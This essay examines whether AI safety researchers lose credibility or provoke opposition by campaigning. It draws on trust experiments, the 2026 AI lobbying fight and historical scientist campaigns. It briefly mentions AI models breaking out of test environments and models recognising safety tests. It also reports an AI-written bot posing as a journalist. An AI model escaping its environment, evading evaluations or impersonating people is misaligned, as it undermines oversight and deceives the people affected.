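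People have judged scientists more harshly for activism, such as marching or getting arrested. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 491 Americans profiles of two environmental scientists. One gave public lectures and talked to the media, while the other attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist as slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. In a second study, 636 people rated a scientist who took part in civil disobedience as less competent than one who only taught and did research, and they trusted the activist's field less.

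But the activist in the first study also described their research as "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics". Few researchers would say that publicly, and it may have reduced trust more than the rallies did. Each participant also read both profiles, which probably made the contrast more obvious than it would be in ordinary life.

Thürmer and colleagues estimated the effect in their first study at about 0.15 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, Kotcher and colleagues would have needed about 700 readers of each post instead of 200. So the two results are compatible, and advocacy may often slightly reduce trust, by an amount the earlier experiment was too small to detect reliably.

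Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested how 2,856 Americans responded to protests against oil and gas drilling. People trusted a scientist who joined the protest about as much as one who only endorsed it. But both scientists had taken a side, so, as Thürmer and colleagues point out, the comparison can't show whether taking a side reduces trust. A scientist's involvement also did not reduce public support for drilling.

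Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* describes a review that found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or weakens scientists' credibility. Where there were effects, they were modest. The reviewers summarised the studies without pooling them into one estimate, so a small average loss of credibility remains possible.

Most of these averages may also miss the quality that matters most to a safety researcher, impartiality. On Kotcher's credibility scale, which van Sebille and colleagues reused, people rate whether a scientist is expert, intelligent, competent, trustworthy, honest, sincere, sensitive, concerned about society and caring, but not whether the scientist is impartial. According to van Sebille and colleagues, Viktoria Cologna and colleagues did ask about objectivity in 2021 and found that advocacy made scientists seem less objective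 but not less trustworthy or honest. If the officials in the opening example considered the researcher honest and kind but too quick to see danger, they would still discount the warning.

### Party politics

Taking sides between political parties is riskier than recommending a policy on one's own subject. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Floyd Jiuyun Zhang (2023) showed the endorsement to some of the 4,260 Americans in an experiment. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less, and they asked for fewer of its articles about COVID vaccines when he offered them. Their trust in scientists in general also fell. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement barely changed opinions of either candidate.

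Individual scientists also lose credibility by showing which party they support. In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real ones. Participants rated strong Republicans 39% less credible than neutral scientists and strong Democrats 11% less credible. The losses were 9% for moderate Republicans and 7% for moderate Democrats. A second sample of 2,000 people gave similar results. Most of the distrust came from supporters of the other party, and Democrats found Democratic scientists about as credible as neutral ones.

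Scientists can lose some people's trust even if they never mention a political party. In another test, Republicans found economists less credible when the economists shared research that conflicted with Republican views on a politically charged subject. So if AI regulation becomes a partisan issue, researchers could lose trust just by telling the public about findings on AI's dangers.

The organisers of the March for Science, in April 2017, presented it as nonpartisan, but many people saw it as a protest against President Trump. Thürmer and colleagues describe a survey taken just before and after the march, in which liberals' attitudes to scientists improved and conservatives' got worse. The survey had no comparison group that hadn't heard of the march, so other news may have contributed to these changes. If the two changes were equal, average trust would be unchanged, but scientists would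 find it harder to persuade a legislature in which they needed votes from both parties.

### What people say they want

In polls, most people approve of scientists who advocate. *The Public Wants Scientists to Be More Involved in Policy Debates*, a Scientific American article by a co-author of Cologna's 2021 study, reports on a survey of about 900 people. In the survey, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate specific climate policies, compared with 59% of American climate researchers.

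Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) later surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust in scientists was moderately high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. Most respondents (83%) wanted scientists to communicate with the public. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and Thürmer and colleagues put the share who agreed at 54%. Americans are more divided. In another survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

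These answers are a poor guide to what happens when a scientist actually advocates something. People who approve of advocacy in general may be imagining policies they like. In the 2021 survey, only 62% of respondents in the United States and 51% in Germany supported scientists advocating carbon taxes. Most respondents did not endorse scientists taking part in protests.

People can also think that scientists are entitled to advocate and still discount what they say. Most of us think defendants should have lawyers, but we don't treat a defence lawyer's speech as neutral evidence. People can also approve of scientists' role in policy while doubting their motives. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 survey in which only 23% of Americans thought concern for the public's best interests influenced climate scientists' findings most of the time.

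### Trust in AI researchers

AI researchers may begin with less trust than climate scientists. The 68-country survey did not ask about separate fields, but researchers working with the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. People especially doubted that AI scientists were careful about unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less divided by politics.

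This distrust could help safety researchers, who share the public's doubts about how careful AI developers are. It could also hurt them if the public doesn't distinguish them from the people building the models, and some safety researchers do work for the same companies. Research cited by Beall and colleagues found that people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they saw as more interested in personal gain.

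A safety researcher who works for an AI company will therefore struggle to convince people that its latest model is safe, however good the evidence. The same researcher's warning about the model may be more convincing than an outsider's, because people tend to trust speakers who seem to act against their own interest. In the opening example, officials might expect an employee to warn them about 90% of dangerous models but only 2% of safe ones, since an employee who raises a false alarm could lose money, friends or a job. A warning would then raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 92%, compared with 69% if it came from the independent researcher.

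The gain disappears if people think the warning is profitable. Some critics believe AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful or to encourage rules that would burden smaller competitors. Coxon seemed to give up more money for his warning because, by his own account, he left too early to keep any Anthropic shares. Colleagues who supported him and stayed at the company probably risked less, especially since its chief executive soon said he mostly agreed. A former employee who later earns a living from warnings also has a new financial reason to make them.

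Independent research groups have a different conflict of interest. Some of their donors also pay for campaigns for AI regulation, so a group may worry that reassuring results will cost it money, even if no donor has suggested this. Publishing donors' names lets readers judge for themselves, but this openness may also make the group less credible. The experiments in *Values in environmental research* suggest that scientists who state their values can seem less credible to the public. The effect depended partly on whether people shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusions went against those values.

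For an AI safety group, a conclusion that goes against its values would be that a model is less dangerous than the group's supporters feared. If the group publishes such results as prominently as its warnings, officials have reason to think it wouldn't warn them about every model. This is probably more convincing than claiming to be independent, and it is also good research practice.

### Predictions that fail

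The experiments don't measure what happens to trust when a warning seems to turn out wrong. Suppose a researcher correctly puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% a year. There is a 59% chance that no catastrophe will have happened after five years, and by then many people will remember only that the researcher predicted one. The problem is worse for a campaigner who leaves out the probability, or who names a year because it makes a better headline.

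Researchers also can't earn trust from a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to credit them. They can earn it by predicting smaller events that people can check. For example, those who had said that models might break out of their test environments could point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers should publish their failed predictions too, since anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right.

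### Where the loss is documented

Of the five degrees of engagement, publishing without doing anything more has not been shown to reduce trust. Explaining findings to the public can reduce it when the findings conflict with the audience's politics, as happened to the economists who shared politically charged research. The effect in other cases is hard to judge because most experiments used a scientist who explains findings as the baseline. Most documented losses of trust occur at the next degree, when individual scientists state their own political or policy views. These losses are small or absent for popular policies, and larger for some unpopular ones and for party politics.

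There is almost no evidence on how campaigning by a whole research organisation affects trust. The closest case is *Nature*'s endorsement of a presidential candidate, which is a poor model for a safety group backing a bill. An organisation's campaign could damage trust more than one researcher's opinion, because the organisation's name also appears on papers by colleagues who may disagree with the campaign. Funding a separate campaign group might avoid this, but no experiment covered here tested it. If the research group hides the funding and a journalist finds it, people may reasonably conclude that the group was only pretending to be neutral. Announcing the grant at the start would avoid that accusation, but the group would then seem less separate from the campaign.

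We also learn little from the experiments about officials and AI developers, the people safety researchers most need to convince. They can often check the research themselves, or ask somebody who can, so they may care less about a researcher's politics than the public does. But they may also remember for much longer who campaigned against them. A safety group could test officials' reactions fairly cheaply by sending them the same report on a model, telling a randomly chosen half that its authors also campaign for stricter laws, and asking all of them how far they would rely on it.

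## How campaigns provoke opposition and can help what they oppose

Researchers can campaign without losing anyone's trust and still end up further from the policy they want. Opponents may organise, one political party may take up the cause and make the other party less likely to support it, or the researchers' warnings may convince investors that AI is powerful enough to be worth building. Campaigning may also make it harder for researchers to notice when they are wrong.

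### The reaction of September 2026

In the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, many accounts on X attacked the people and organisations that warn about AI. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting this criticism, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, the evaluation group, or argued that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, but each spiked right after the resignation.

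Johnston found that accounts with ties to the AI industry or the White House produced or amplified much of this criticism. These included the accounts of two industry-linked political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX". But some of the heaviest posters had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing critics who think talk of danger is hype.

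Johnston is not a neutral observer. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that he works at The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies and ran his analysis in its own publication. He acknowledges that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism.

His data show who was vocal, but they are weak evidence of coordination. He chose the accounts because they were attacking safety groups, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all critics have industry ties. The timing doesn't establish coordination either, because people who dislike AI regulation would all have had a reason to post that week, just as the pedestrians in Weber's example all open their umbrellas when it rains. The same method would probably also have found a September spike among safety advocates, and many accounts with a common funder.

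Payments are better evidence than timing. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from the same publisher, reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to share articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns had links to Innovation Council Action. *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of that group's three directors are senior executives at the venture firm of Sacks, who advises Trump on AI.

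In April, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode received questions from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to report for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Calvin found no record of such a reporter. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that a detection tool flagged the email as AI-written and that the site's code contained a system for conducting automated interviews. Johnston traced a connection to OpenAI's political operation. One clue was that people had shared the site's articles on X only four times, and the president of a public relations firm accounted for about half of that activity. This clue would be weak evidence on its own, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for the apparently invented reporter.

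It is less clear that safety campaigns caused the opposition. Companies usually resist rules that could cost them money, however they are proposed. Andreessen Horowitz fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Leading the Future launched a year before Coxon resigned. The resignation probably made existing opponents more vocal and gave them new targets.

Technical groups can also be drawn into political fights even if they avoid campaigning. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compares AI safety experts to the "counter-disinformation" researchers whom it accuses of building a censorship industry. It attacks METR partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. METR mostly evaluates models, but pressure was growing to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Johnston thinks an essay by Anthropic's chief executive drew attention to groups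 like METR. The AI industry's allies have reason to target anyone who might gain power over the industry, including people who didn't ask for that power.

### Who pays for the warnings

Critics, in turn, claim that somebody organises and pays for the warnings. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that DEY, a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had said that he was not working with any outside organisation. One source also said that DEY had arranged interviews for Nate Soares of MIRI in advance, to coincide with Coxon's resignation.

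Somebody whose post has reached tens of millions of people may well need help with interview requests, and DEY could have started providing it after the thread spread. The claim that the firm booked Soares beforehand matters more, because it would mean that the firm knew what was coming, but it rests on a single anonymous source.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and has long worked to build it, argues that Coxon feared AI before he worked on it. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people interested in politics and technology. In 2022, according to the Capital Research Center, he received a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation that is also behind Coefficient Giving. Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" because the records no longer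 seem to be public. He also concedes that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt.

If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon might have been alarmed whatever he saw inside the companies, so his alarm is weaker evidence about what he saw there. The order of events has no bearing on the accuracy of his account, which several of his colleagues confirmed under their own names.

Safety campaigners pay for publicity, as with MIRI's advertisements and the fellowship for video makers. The physicist and video maker Sabine Hossenfelder has said that she was offered money to say AI will kill us, as Worrall (2026) relates in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* on a blog best known for disputing climate science. Paying people to spread a message doesn't make it false, but if campaigners hide the payment, opponents can truthfully accuse them of concealment instead of attacking the argument.

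### Money in the 2026 elections

The most expensive part of the fight took place through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in backing and seemed likely to dominate. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the group had gone a full quarter without a new donation.

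Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $72.3 million spent by AI-focused super PACs up to 6 November. Groups that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million. These figures cover only spending for or against candidates, so they leave out other spending, such as payments to influencers.

| Network | Main backers | Results in the general election |
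|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost the three competitive races it picked |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Four named Democrats won; one of five named Republicans won |
| Tomorrow Together | Run by veterans of Democratic politics | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

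Party explains most of the results in the table, so they don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and the three losing candidates Leading the Future backed were all Republicans. Public First's message and donors were the same for candidates of both parties, but the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. In one Florida district, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First.

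The perfect record of the last two groups is also less impressive than it looks. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted, so they had ten different targets between them, two of whom Leading the Future was backing. If each target had an 80% chance of losing anyway and the races were independent, all ten would lose 11% of the time. A national wave affecting every race would make that outcome more likely. Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

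In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though few had put AI among their top issues in the spring. This difference may overstate how much concern about AI grew, because people tend to rate an issue as important when a pollster names it, and many of these voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

Money may have more effect before an election, by changing what candidates are willing to say. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, and in 2025 many members of both parties voted for a law the industry wanted, though the arrival of a friendly president also helped. After November 2026, politicians can at least no longer assume that all the large political donations in AI come from one side. But much of the money on both sides came from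 people who build AI, which makes it harder for safety groups to present the contest as the public against the industry.

### What happened to climate change

Most people don't have time to study every policy, so they often look at which party supports it, a signal political scientists call a party cue. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) asked American students to judge welfare programmes. Liberal students supported a harsh programme when he told them Democrats backed it, and conservative students supported a generous one when he told them Republicans did. Both groups believed they had judged the programmes on their merits.

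Climate change shows how large this effect can be outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, just under half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans.

In the autumn of 1997, the Clinton administration campaigned for action on climate change before the negotiations in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser (2000) compared national surveys from before and after the campaign. Average opinion had barely moved, but strong Democrats had shifted towards the administration's view and strong Republicans away from it. The campaign had helped to divide the parties, which a campaigner who looked only at the average would have missed.

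Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) later compared decades of news coverage with polls. Republican scepticism of climate change tended to rise after coverage of what Democratic politicians said, which suggests that people also react against what the other party says. Advocates weren't the only cause. Oil and coal companies paid to spread doubt, and Republican politicians had their own reasons to oppose limits on fossil fuels.

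A campaign that features politicians from both parties can still meet partisan opposition. In 2008 Al Gore's climate group ran a television advertisement showing the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich together on a sofa. When Gingrich ran for president a few years later, he called appearing in it one of the dumbest things he had done.

### Whether partisan attention helps a popular issue

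Supporters of the two American parties have begun to divide over AI, but they disagree more about how frightening it is than about whether somebody should control it. In YouGov's 2023 survey, conservatives were 3 points more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity. By 2026 they were 17 points less likely. Yet nearly three-quarters of Republicans in an autumn poll put safety ahead of innovation.

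In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that AI safety funders worry too much about polarization. According to garrison, when a partisan takes up a popular issue, the partisan looks better and the issue looks no worse. As evidence, garrison writes that Trump backed down over tariffs and over his deployment of federal agents to Minneapolis, both times under fierce partisan criticism, because his policies were unpopular. Similarly, when Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wingers agreed with him while insulting him. In garrison's view, Trump may be the only person who can bring about a pause, and persuading him will require making the issue much more salient, which partisans with large audiences can do. The post also recommends funding right-wing groups, since garrison expects few of them to refuse money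 from a donor who also funds the left.

These examples were chosen to support the argument, and others count against it. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. Democrats pushed hard for the proposal, but in April 2013 it got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. It failed despite its popularity and the attention it received because the opposing senators cared more about the voters in their own party who felt strongly. Tariffs also differ from AI in that shoppers and investors felt their cost immediately.

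The YouGov figures fit the argument better. Three years of growing publicity seem to have won over many liberals without losing conservatives. But without the publicity, conservatives' concern might have risen too. We also can't use the figures to isolate the period since the president called the fear a hoax, when a party cue would have started to affect opinion.

The votes against data centres don't settle the question either, because ballot measures don't carry party labels. A more direct test would be to describe the same AI bill to everyone and randomly name Sanders, a Republican senator or nobody as its sponsor.

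Partisan attention probably helps a popular policy while the other party's leaders are still undecided, but for AI that period may be ending. A safety group can still work with partisans, but if it needs 60 votes in the Senate, more support from people who already agree won't make up for losing the few Republicans who might agree.

### Whether early warnings helped build the companies

A different objection is that safety advocates helped create the companies they now warn about, and the history supports at least part of this. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute now called MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funded work on AI's dangers, also invested. Google bought the company in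 2014.

OpenAI began partly as a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman had written that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later released in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and gave DeepMind's funding and the decision to start OpenAI as examples. Altman was teasing an opponent, but as a co-founder he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

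Anthropic's founders in turn left OpenAI, partly over safety. Tallinn led their first large funding round in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to effective altruist causes, led the next. Each company's founders were trying to make AI safer than their rivals would, but they also added another competitor to the race.

Somebody would arguably have built these companies anyway. Legg had been interested in machine intelligence for years before the summit, and other investors existed. If, without DeepMind, there had been a 25% chance each year that someone else would found and fund a similar laboratory, the average wait would have been four years. At 50%, it would have been two. Nobody knows the right figure, but it must have risen after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and large technology companies began competing for researchers. Google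 employees outside DeepMind invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

The argument that someone else would have done the same thing is weaker for OpenAI. Google had built a capable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but had been slow to release it, so OpenAI may have started the commercial race earlier than anyone else would have. But its safety-minded founders also funded research on controlling AI that a more ordinary company might have skipped. Whether the world gained depends on how valuable that research was compared with a year or two of delay, and on how differently other founders would have behaved in their place.

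The episode is weak evidence against public campaigns in particular, because the warnings that inspired these founders reached them through books, conferences and private introductions. Many safety researchers preferred those channels because they feared publicity would start a race. By 2026 anyone rich enough to fund a leading AI company had already heard that AI might be powerful. Governments may be the exception, since an official who learns that superintelligence could decide a war may want to build it first.

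### Extinction as a sales pitch

Warnings might still help existing companies. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and also work as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares at valuations around a trillion dollars, and investors need to believe the technology is extraordinary to pay that much. Serazio writes that if AI could end civilisation, it can surely handle some emails. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment followed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

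But ChatGPT's success could again explain both, and Serazio's own research offers some evidence against his view. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and helping people start businesses. If fear of extinction sold AI to the public, we might expect at least one company to try it in a paid advertisement. Brockman and Andreessen would also have less reason to spend millions opposing people whose warnings promote AI.

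But a story that puts off a customer choosing an email assistant may impress an investor who wants to own the most powerful technology in the world. Warnings help a company's share price most when they describe only AI's power. A warning that also describes what the company can't yet control, and what a regulator should therefore forbid, is much less useful to the company because it gives investors a reason to expect delays.

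### Changing one's mind after campaigning

Suppose the research group with the improved safety test persuades a legislature to require it, and a year later one of its own staff finds that models can recognise the new test too. If the group had only published papers, it could report the finding in another paper. Because it campaigned, it would also have to tell its allies, its donors and the bill's sponsor that they had fought for the wrong thing, and it might put this off by deciding that the finding needs a few more months of checking.

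People can also talk themselves into a position. Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which randomly assign speakers to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. The debaters were experienced and knew their side had been chosen at random, so campaigners who chose their cause and whose salaries depend on it are presumably more susceptible.

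Knowing which side they are on before they see the evidence seems to bias people's judgement more than finding out afterwards. In an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), pairs of participants used the same case file to negotiate over a lawsuit. 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their sides before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. By this logic, a group's judgement of a policy will be less biased if it finishes evaluating the policy before deciding to campaign for it, although this protects it only until new evidence arrives.

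There is almost no direct evidence about research organisations. Debaters argue for only an hour, while an organisation hires people who share its views, loses some who don't and builds relationships around its demands. It is also hard to tell a group that has stopped listening from one that keeps examining the evidence and reaching the same conclusion. MIRI did change its mind about its whole strategy, but that was before it turned to public campaigning. Its leaders have since published a bestseller called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which they would have to contradict publicly if they came to think the danger was much smaller.

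## What happened when earlier technical communities campaigned

Experiments on advocacy last for minutes or weeks, but a technical community may campaign for years before anyone knows whether it was right. People who argue about AI safety advocacy therefore often look at past campaigns. Atomic scientists, molecular biologists and ozone chemists got much of what they asked for, while advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology got very little.

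### Atomic scientists and the bomb

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress began to consider the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission of military and civilian experts. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. The bill appalled many of the scientists who had built the bomb. Daniel Garisto writes in a history for the American Physical Society that they wanted civilian control of atomic energy, fewer limits on sharing research, and international control of atomic weapons.

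The Manhattan Project's scientists first discussed the bill among themselves. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some of the most senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, found it acceptable, but many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. By the end of the month, the project's four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Most were in their twenties and thirties, and *Newsweek* called them the "reluctant lobby", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Message*. In November they founded the federation, which could campaign without committing the laboratories to its positions. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the federation's mission, according to the encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*.

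The scientists got results quickly. Time's *The Atomic Age*, a report from the period, describes a House committee that was "flooded with scientists' protests" and had started to overhaul the bill. President Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge. But the scientists lost on secrecy. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that last-minute changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The law allowed the death penalty in the worst cases, whereas the bill the scientists had defeated had a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

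They also failed to get international control. The physicist Niels Bohr had warned Churchill and Roosevelt about an arms race in 1944, and in June 1946 the United States presented a proposal, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. The Americans offered to give up their bombs in stages as international controls took effect, but the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. By early 1947 the plan had failed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. The two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world.

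The federation says it was "instrumental" in passing the McMahon Act (Federation of American Scientists' *Our History*). The timing supports this, but the scientists had help. The army had a hand in drafting the May-Johnson bill, and several legislators had their own objections to giving the army so much power in peacetime. The scientists also had unusual prestige because they had just built the most powerful weapon in history. That prestige seems to have been enough to sway a divided Congress, but nowhere near enough to make two rival powers trust each other when the scientists asked for international control.

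### Biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had combined DNA from a virus that causes cancer with DNA from a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium. Another scientist objected that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and Berg put the experiment on hold.

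In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked other biologists to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, one kind could give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself. The committee did not ask for a law. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, that everyone obeyed the pause, including scientists who disagreed with it.

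Seven months later, biologists from around the world met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with precautions matched to the risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the work in the United States, then required the scientists it paid to follow such rules, and companies followed them voluntarily.

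The biologists therefore got what they asked for, but it is hard to say whether they prevented any harm, because the dangers they feared turned out to be almost non-existent. Several things could also explain why everyone cooperated. The field was small and one funder dominated it. On the last evening of the conference, a law professor frightened the participants by explaining who might be liable if somebody got hurt. Many of them also wanted to make their own rules before Congress made stricter ones. Michael Imperiale, a scientist interviewed by Michigan Public (2025), doubts that such a meeting could happen again, since the tools are now cheap and widely available.

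Critics have long complained that the organisers of the Asilomar conference excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, and limited discussion to whether the experiments were safe. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists who took part recalls bringing many of the leaders back 25 years later and finding a consensus that the conference had succeeded only because of these limits.

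The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was then secretly starting a large programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the threat one of the most significant and least studied aspects of the meeting. However, according to Grace, David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thinks natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones. It's also unclear what the biologists at the meeting could have done about a secret Soviet programme.

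The organisers also left out most of the public. They invited many journalists and a few lawyers, but the scientists who wrote the rules would benefit if the research continued. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote even among the participants, who insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations. The organisers then edited the recommendations further. Some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, were not reassured. Their city council temporarily banned some of the research and set up a review board of mostly non-scientists.

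Historians still disagree about what kind of precedent Asilomar set. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that Luis Campos, the lead organiser of a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, described three competing memories of it: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of good science, and an elitist meeting that shut people out. All three seem partly right. The third is the most troubling for AI, because many of the people who could write the rules own shares in the companies that would have to follow them.

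### Rowland, Molina and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1973 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, and that one chlorine atom could destroy as many as 100,000 molecules of ozone. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

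Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first told other scientists that CFCs could destroy ozone, in the journal *Nature* in June 1974, and held a press conference three months later at a meeting of the American Chemical Society. Rowland then spent more than a decade telling reporters, state legislatures and Congress that CFCs should be banned. He was giving his own view on policy and had no organisation behind him, though environmental groups soon took up the cause.

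The CFC industry fought back. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the environmental campaign group EIA, reports that DuPont, the largest manufacturer, ran a full-page advertisement in 1975 warning against letting a valuable industry be "hypothesized out of existence". *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of Rowland, reports that the head of an aerosol company suggested in 1977 that the KGB had orchestrated the criticism of CFCs. Industry officials followed Rowland to his talks and asked hostile questions.

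Rowland lost some of his standing because of his campaign. Finlayson-Pitts, Blake and Ravishankara (2022), in *F. Sherwood Rowland*, write that he received few if any invitations to give seminars for almost a decade and that few graduate students applied to work with him. The New Statesman (2012) reports that James Lovelock, whose measurements had prompted the research, thought Rowland was going too far. But Rowland joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1978, won some of the country's top chemistry prizes and kept his federal grants, and in 1995 he and Molina shared a Nobel prize. His manner may explain some of the hostility, since he once called another scientist's explanation "the tooth fairy theory".

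Rowland was still seen as an advocate after the evidence supported him. In March 1988 a NASA report showed that CFCs were destroying ozone faster than scientists had thought. That same month, a television news programme dropped Rowland from a discussion of the subject. DuPont had complained that the discussion set environmentalists against business, and a company official had suggested a "true, objective scientist" instead. The replacement had chaired the NASA panel on which Rowland also served, so he could pass as an honest broker in a way that Rowland could not.

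Rowland and Molina's first big success was with spray cans, which used 55% of the CFCs made in the United States in 1976. The National Academy of Sciences supported their theory that year, and in 1978 two federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all aerosol sprays. Finlayson-Pitts and colleagues credit the ban to Congress, which had heard the two chemists testify, but Congress left the rule to the agencies. World CFC production dipped and then rose again as other uses grew.

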